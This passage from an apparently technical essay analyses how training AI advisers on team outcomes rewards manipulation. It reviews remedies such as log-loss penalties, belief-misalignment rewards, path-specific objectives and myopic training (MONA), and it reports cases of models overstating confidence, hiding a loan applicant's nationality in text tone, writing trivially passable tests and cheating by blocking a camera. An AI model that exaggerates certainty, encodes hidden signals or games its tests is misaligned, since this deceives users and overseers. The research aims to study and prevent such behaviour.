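Log-loss is strictly proper, so stating honest probabilities minimizes the average penalty. The weight w sets how much the penalty counts against the team's payoff. The person in the earlier example accepts answers only at 90%, although a threshold of 75% would serve them best. If an answer has a 0.8 chance of being right, stating 90% instead of 80% raises the team's payoff by 0.1. It also raises the average log-loss from 0.500 to 0.545, so honesty scores higher if w is above about 2.3.

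Suppose the person's threshold is 85%. Exaggerating still gains 0.1, but stating 85% raises the log-loss by only 0.009, so w has to be above 11 for the honest figure to score higher. Log-loss barely changes near the honest figure, but the person switches abruptly from solving to accepting at the threshold. So whatever the weight, some small exaggerations score higher on answers whose true chance is just below the threshold.

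A heavier weight has greater drawbacks. The person who receives an honest 80% probability solves the case alone, and the team loses the 0.1 that exaggeration would have gained. The model must also improve its probabilities on every case, including those that people solve without it, so it loses the specialisation that Bansal and colleagues wanted from team training.

The developer also has to choose the right penalty. One that measures only calibration doesn't penalize a model for showing 95% both on answers that are certain and on answers with a 0.8 chance of being right. Log-loss penalizes this blending, averaging 0.199 for the blended figures and 0.125 for honest ones, so a weight of about 0.35 is enough to outweigh the 0.025 that blending gains in training. Counting the model's own errors also discourages copying. In the earlier example, copying people's confident mistakes lowered the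 team's error rate by three points and raised the model's own by ten. The accurate model scores better in training if its own errors count more than three tenths as much as the team's, but the team then makes three more mistakes in 100 cases.

#### Penalising false beliefs

A written explanation may not contain a probability to score. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) instead measures what the listener ends up believing. In one of its four dialogue tasks, a language model that knows a house's features tries to persuade a buyer, played by another language model, to visit the house. After each message, the researchers estimate the buyer's beliefs about the features and compare them with the truth. They call the gap belief misalignment.

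Belief misalignment matched human judgments of deception better than four other measures. One of these, an older measure, adds up how far the listener's beliefs move in any direction, so it counts a helpful correction the same as a lie. Training with a reward that penalized deception reduced deceptive behaviour by 77.6% compared with other instruction-tuned models. The listeners were simulated, so the result doesn't show that real buyers would have ended up with more accurate beliefs.

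A penalty on false beliefs can also favour a false signal. The sceptical radiologist from the discussion of manipulation believes 75% when shown an honest 90%, and 84% when shown a false 99%. The false figure leaves the radiologist's belief six points from the honest 90% instead of 15, so it incurs a smaller penalty. A developer who wants true statements as well as true beliefs has to penalise false statements too. The penalty on beliefs also depends on a simulated listener, which training can exploit just as it can exploit a simulated decision-maker.

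#### Adapting only the display

Developers can instead train the model for accuracy, freeze it, and let team training change only how the screen presents its answers. With its answers fixed, the model can't copy people's mistakes, but the team loses any benefit from a model that specialises. In Amin and colleagues' simulation, the model trained for teamwork gave the team 1.8 points more than the standard model did, a gain this remedy would rule out.

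Training can make the display misleading even when the program's answers are frozen. Vodrahalli and colleagues adapted only the display, and training made it overstate confidence. A stricter rule would let training choose only among true displays, such as the program's record on similar scans or a comparison with the radiologist's own record. Some true displays would still influence radiologists more than others, but radiologists could check what they saw.

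### Leaving out gains that come through trust

A developer can also change which effects of an output count towards the score. In this simplified diagram, each arrow shows one thing affecting another:

```
model's output ───> person's trust ───> person's decision ───> score
       │                                       ^
       └───────────────────────────────────────┘
```

The model's output affects the decision by informing the person about this case. It also changes how much they trust the model, which affects this decision and later ones. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose an objective that counts gains along some such routes and leaves out others. They call a variable "delicate" if designers can't easily write a reward for it and deliberate influence on it can easily do harm. Their main example is the preferences of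 a content recommender's users, and trust fits the description too.

The method scores each output as if the delicate variable had developed the way it would have under some default behaviour. If Z is trust, a is the output and d is the default, the objective is

U(a, Z under d) instead of U(a, Z under a).

In the two-week example, false certainty scored higher because it raised the clinician's later reliance. Suppose the default is honest marking, under which reliance stays at 50%. The increase in reliance then no longer counts, so false certainty scores 78 + 80 = 158 and honesty scores 160.

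The model may still respond to trust, for example by explaining more to a sceptic. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 point. The short way earns 10, but a person blocks it, and the agent can push that person into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and scores 10. An agent whose objective treats the person's position as delicate takes the long way and scores 1, but it takes the short way if the person falls in by accident. The lower score is intended, since the original reward left out the harm to the person.

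They also tested the method in the simulated news site that Krueger and colleagues built. They treated readers' interests as delicate and readers' loyalty as fair to influence, and they corrected the score used to choose which recommenders survived. Interests drifted less, accuracy didn't fall noticeably, and training took less than 15% longer. But some drift remained, since even a random recommender changes these simulated readers. Removing the incentive to influence something makes a system safe only if the influence that remains as a side effect is harmless. An adviser that habitually overstates its confidence would distort people's trust even if training no longer rewarded it.

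#### Advice works only through the person

The hard part is choosing what to treat as delicate. In the first section's example, the clinician is right on 70% of scans. Model A is right on 85%, and the clinician follows it half the time. Model B is right on 82%, and the clinician follows it nine times in ten. The table shows how many scans in 100 each team gets right, depending on what the objective holds fixed.

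| What the objective holds fixed | Score with Model A | Score with Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.5 | 80.8 |
| How often the clinician follows the model, at 50% | 77.5 | 76 |
| The clinician's final decision, at the unaided reading | 70 | 70 |

If the final decision is held fixed during training, the AI cannot influence it, but every output earns the same score, so the AI has nothing to learn from. If reliance is held fixed instead, the more accurate model ranks higher, just as it would if the models were scored without a human. That defeats the purpose of training on team results, because an accurate low confidence score that makes a clinician look again is useful only if it changes reliance. Carroll and colleagues found the same dilemma when they compared objectives for settings where preferences change, as the strictest objectives often allowed the AI only to do nothing.

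Holding only general trust fixed is a compromise. Training still rewards the model when its warning about a scan changes what the clinician does with that scan, but not for a lasting rise in reliance, even if the model's record justifies one. If the clinician began to follow Model A on 60 scans in 100 because it had proved accurate, the team would gain 1.5 scans, but training would not reward that. The model could also still exaggerate about a single case, because this doesn't require a change in general trust.

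The method needs a model of human responses that separates trust from the direct effect of an output. Developers would have to simulate how trust would have developed under the default, because experiments alone can't measure such effects over several steps, according to Farquhar and colleagues. They add that psychological states are hard to observe and that deciding which ones are delicate is an ethical choice.

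### Scoring one decision at a time

Training on one decision at a time also removes the reward for trust that pays off later, without requiring a model of trust. For this to work, developers must also avoid choosing among versions by their results over several weeks. The drawback is still that the adviser gets no reward for teaching.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) try to recover some of that foresight in *MONA*. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, trains a model on one step at a time but adds an overseer's judgment of how useful the step will be later. For example, a clinician makes more mistakes at first with a better but unfamiliar test, but an overseer who expects the clinician to learn could give the adviser credit now for recommending it.

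One of their experiments resembles giving advice. A language model had to rewrite a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan using only the rewritten text. In the invented data, nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while the sign of the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in the tone of the rewritten text and scored higher than was possible without that information. With one-step training, it reached about the best score possible without using nationality.

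The researchers then replaced the source of approval with a frozen model that read the summary and made the decision, and they rewarded the summary based on the quality of that decision. The hidden signal returned within the one-step training, as the summariser learned to influence the frozen reader through tone. This reader works like the human response model in a team objective, so shortening the horizon doesn't stop an adviser from influencing the reader within the current decision.

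Farquhar and colleagues conclude that approval should depend on whether a step looks good to the overseer, not on what happens afterwards. An adviser trained this way would again be scored on approval, which can reward answers that merely sound right. They acknowledge that their method can't prevent sycophancy within a single reply.

A lower measured score can be misleading. In a programming task, a model wrote tests and then code to pass them. After one-step training, it scored lower on its own tests than after ordinary training, but its programs did better on separate, thorough tests, because ordinary training had taught it to write tests that were trivial to pass. But one-step training can reduce actual performance, since it discourages good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. For this reason the researchers advised against using it on the systems of early 2025.

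Performance may drop further when approval comes from a learned overseer. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, used a small grid game in which an agent should push one box into a hole but can cheat by blocking a camera and scoring twice. In the original project, agents cheated 91.5% of the time after ordinary training and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time after one-step training with perfect approval. Heath replaced the perfect approval with predictions from a trained classifier. The best version never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. It trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, so the low figure probably reflects too little training more than a limit of learned approval.

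### Paying people to think for themselves

Another remedy changes how people respond. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, start from the acceptance threshold and its discount for effort. They add a bonus θ for solving a case alone and getting it right. With the notation used earlier, the threshold becomes

a + (θa − λ)/(1 + β).

The effort discount disappears if the bonus θ equals λ/a, the effort cost divided by the person's accuracy. For a person who is right on 80% of cases, with an effort cost of 0.5 and a mistake penalty of 1, the threshold for accepting an answer is 0.55 without a bonus. A bonus of 0.625 raises it to 0.8, so the person accepts an answer only if it is at least as likely to be right as their own.

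An experiment tested two kinds of bonus with 180 people, 60 in each group, who had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images. Participants saw an AI's answer and a rough confidence level, then either accepted the answer or chose their own from 16 categories. One group earned a fixed amount for every right answer. A second group earned half as much, plus a bonus for each right answer they chose themselves. A third group also earned half as much, plus a larger bonus, but only when the AI's confidence was low.

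| | No bonus | Bonus on every image | Bonus only where the AI is unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer directly | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Chose to answer alone, then gave the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
| Final accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy on images where people usually beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Images finished, out of 30 | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

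Both bonuses greatly reduced direct acceptance, but some of that drop was only apparent because participants could reject the AI's answer, enter the same answer themselves and collect the bonus. Several wrote that they had done so. The second row also includes people who honestly reached the same answer, so it overstates the gaming. People also became less willing to accept the AI's answer on images where it usually did better than they did.

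The evidence for the accuracy gains is weak. Holstein and colleagues report that the targeted bonus raised final accuracy significantly (p < 0.001), but only by 0.09 standard deviations. With 60 people in each group, a difference that small normally gives a t-statistic of about 0.5. They report 5.04, probably because their weighted analysis treated the data as if there had been thousands of participants. The drop in direct acceptance is large enough to hold up despite this problem, but the gain of about seven points on the images where people usually beat the AI may be due to chance.

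The targeted bonus also slowed participants down. Multiplying average accuracy by the number of images finished gives about 15.4 right answers per person, compared with 16.3 without a bonus. Participants with the targeted bonus reported more mental effort, which accounted for roughly a quarter of the drop in images finished. Saving effort is sometimes a good reason to accept a slightly less accurate answer, and a bonus discourages that too.

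A bonus can even give the model a new incentive to overstate its confidence. Suppose the person's threshold for accepting an answer is now 0.8, but the team objective still subtracts their effort. If an answer has a 0.7 chance of being right, an honest report of 70% leads the person to solve the case, which scores 0.1, while a false report of 80% leads them to accept the answer, which scores 0.4. The developer therefore has to change the training score and the bonus together. Basing the bonus on the model's stated confidence is also risky, because a model trained on team results could prevent the bonus from applying by sounding more certain. The AI in the experiment was fixed, so it couldn't learn to do this.

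#### Telling people whom to trust

A learned policy can also advise people on whether to follow the AI. *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits* (Henrique and Santos, 2025) uses an algorithm that chooses one option for each case and learns from the resulting reward. The algorithm estimates the best answer from the facts of the case and the opinions of the person and the AI. It then labels each opinion as one to trust if it matches that estimate, or to distrust if it doesn't.

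On data from three sets of earlier experiments, following the algorithm's estimates would have earned 10% to 38% more reward than the original participants earned. No participant saw the labels, so these figures measure how well the algorithm, in effect a second AI adviser, chooses between opinions. People would match them only if they always obeyed it.

The labels are meant to change whom people follow, so they do steer reliance. Whether training rewards misleading labels depends on the score. This algorithm learns from whether its own choice was right, so exaggerating the labels doesn't raise its score. If a developer trained it on what people decided after seeing the labels, it would have the same incentive as the original model, and strong labels would score higher with a sceptic who ignored mild ones. Policies that decide when to show advice, such as Giacchetta and colleagues', already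 learn from people's decisions, so withholding a prediction can raise their score.

### Telling users and letting them choose

Disclosing the adjustment removes the false impression that makes steering manipulative. A developer could show both figures, with a note such as "the program's own confidence is 75%, and we show 89% because most people discount it", or could leave the adjustment off until the user switches it on. Holstein and colleagues similarly recommend that workers know when a bonus is available and how the rule works, and that they help decide how to trade accuracy against mental effort and pay.

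The arithmetic in the section on manipulation assumed that a sceptical radiologist who learned the exact rule would also stop distrusting the program. If they still take 15 points off every figure, they treat a displayed 99%, which they know means 94.5% on average, as 79.5%. That is just below their own 80% accuracy, so they never follow the program. The team then gets 80 scans in 100 right, compared with 85.7 with honest figures, because the altered display no longer separates the best scans from the merely good ones. Printing both the honest and altered figures avoids this loss, because the radiologist can still use the honest one.

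Letting people choose whether to have the figures adjusted helps if they know what kind of user they are. In the earlier hospital example, 80% of users are sceptics, who gain five points from the adjustment, and 20% are enthusiasts, who lose ten. Adjusting the figures for everyone gains two points on average. If only the sceptics switch the adjustment on, the average gain is four points. If all the enthusiasts but only half the sceptics do, the gain disappears. People who rely on a program too much may be the most attracted to a setting that makes it sound more certain.

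Disclosure changes the training incentive only if the human response model is trained on data from informed users. If it is trained on records of people who took the figures at face value, exaggeration still scores well after the hospital has told everyone about it. Some adjustments are also hard to disclose. Vodrahalli and colleagues' display has two numbers that a developer could print on the screen, but no short rule describes the word choices that Shu and colleagues' hint writer learned through reinforcement learning.

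Users could also set the payoffs. A radiologist who says that a check takes little effort, 0.1 in the earlier units, would see the honest 80% with the matching threshold marked at 95%. One who rates the effort at 0.5 would see the threshold marked at 75%. This is the only remedy here that corrects a designer's mistaken assumptions about effort, though a hospital or a patient may want a different trade-off from the radiologist's.

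| Remedy | Condition for the incentive that it removes | What can still reward steering |
|---|---|---|
| Log-loss penalty on stated confidence | A score that rewards false certainty | Small exaggerations near a mistaken threshold, and choices of wording |
| Penalty on false beliefs | A score that ignores what people end up believing | False signals that offset a person's bias, and errors in the simulated listener |
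| Adapting only the display | The model's freedom to change its answers | People's poor responses to honest figures |
| Path-specific objective with trust held fixed | Credit for gains that come through trust | Exaggeration about the current case |
| One decision at a time | Credit for later decisions | Influence on the current decision, and selection among versions over longer periods |
| Bonuses for independent answers | A threshold that is too low because of effort | A training score that still counts that effort |
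| Learned labels for whom to trust | People's difficulty in choosing between their own answer and the AI's | Training the labels on people's final decisions |
| Disclosure and user settings | People's ignorance of the adjustment and, if users set the payoffs, wrong effort costs | Response models based on uninformed users, and adjustments too complex to explain |
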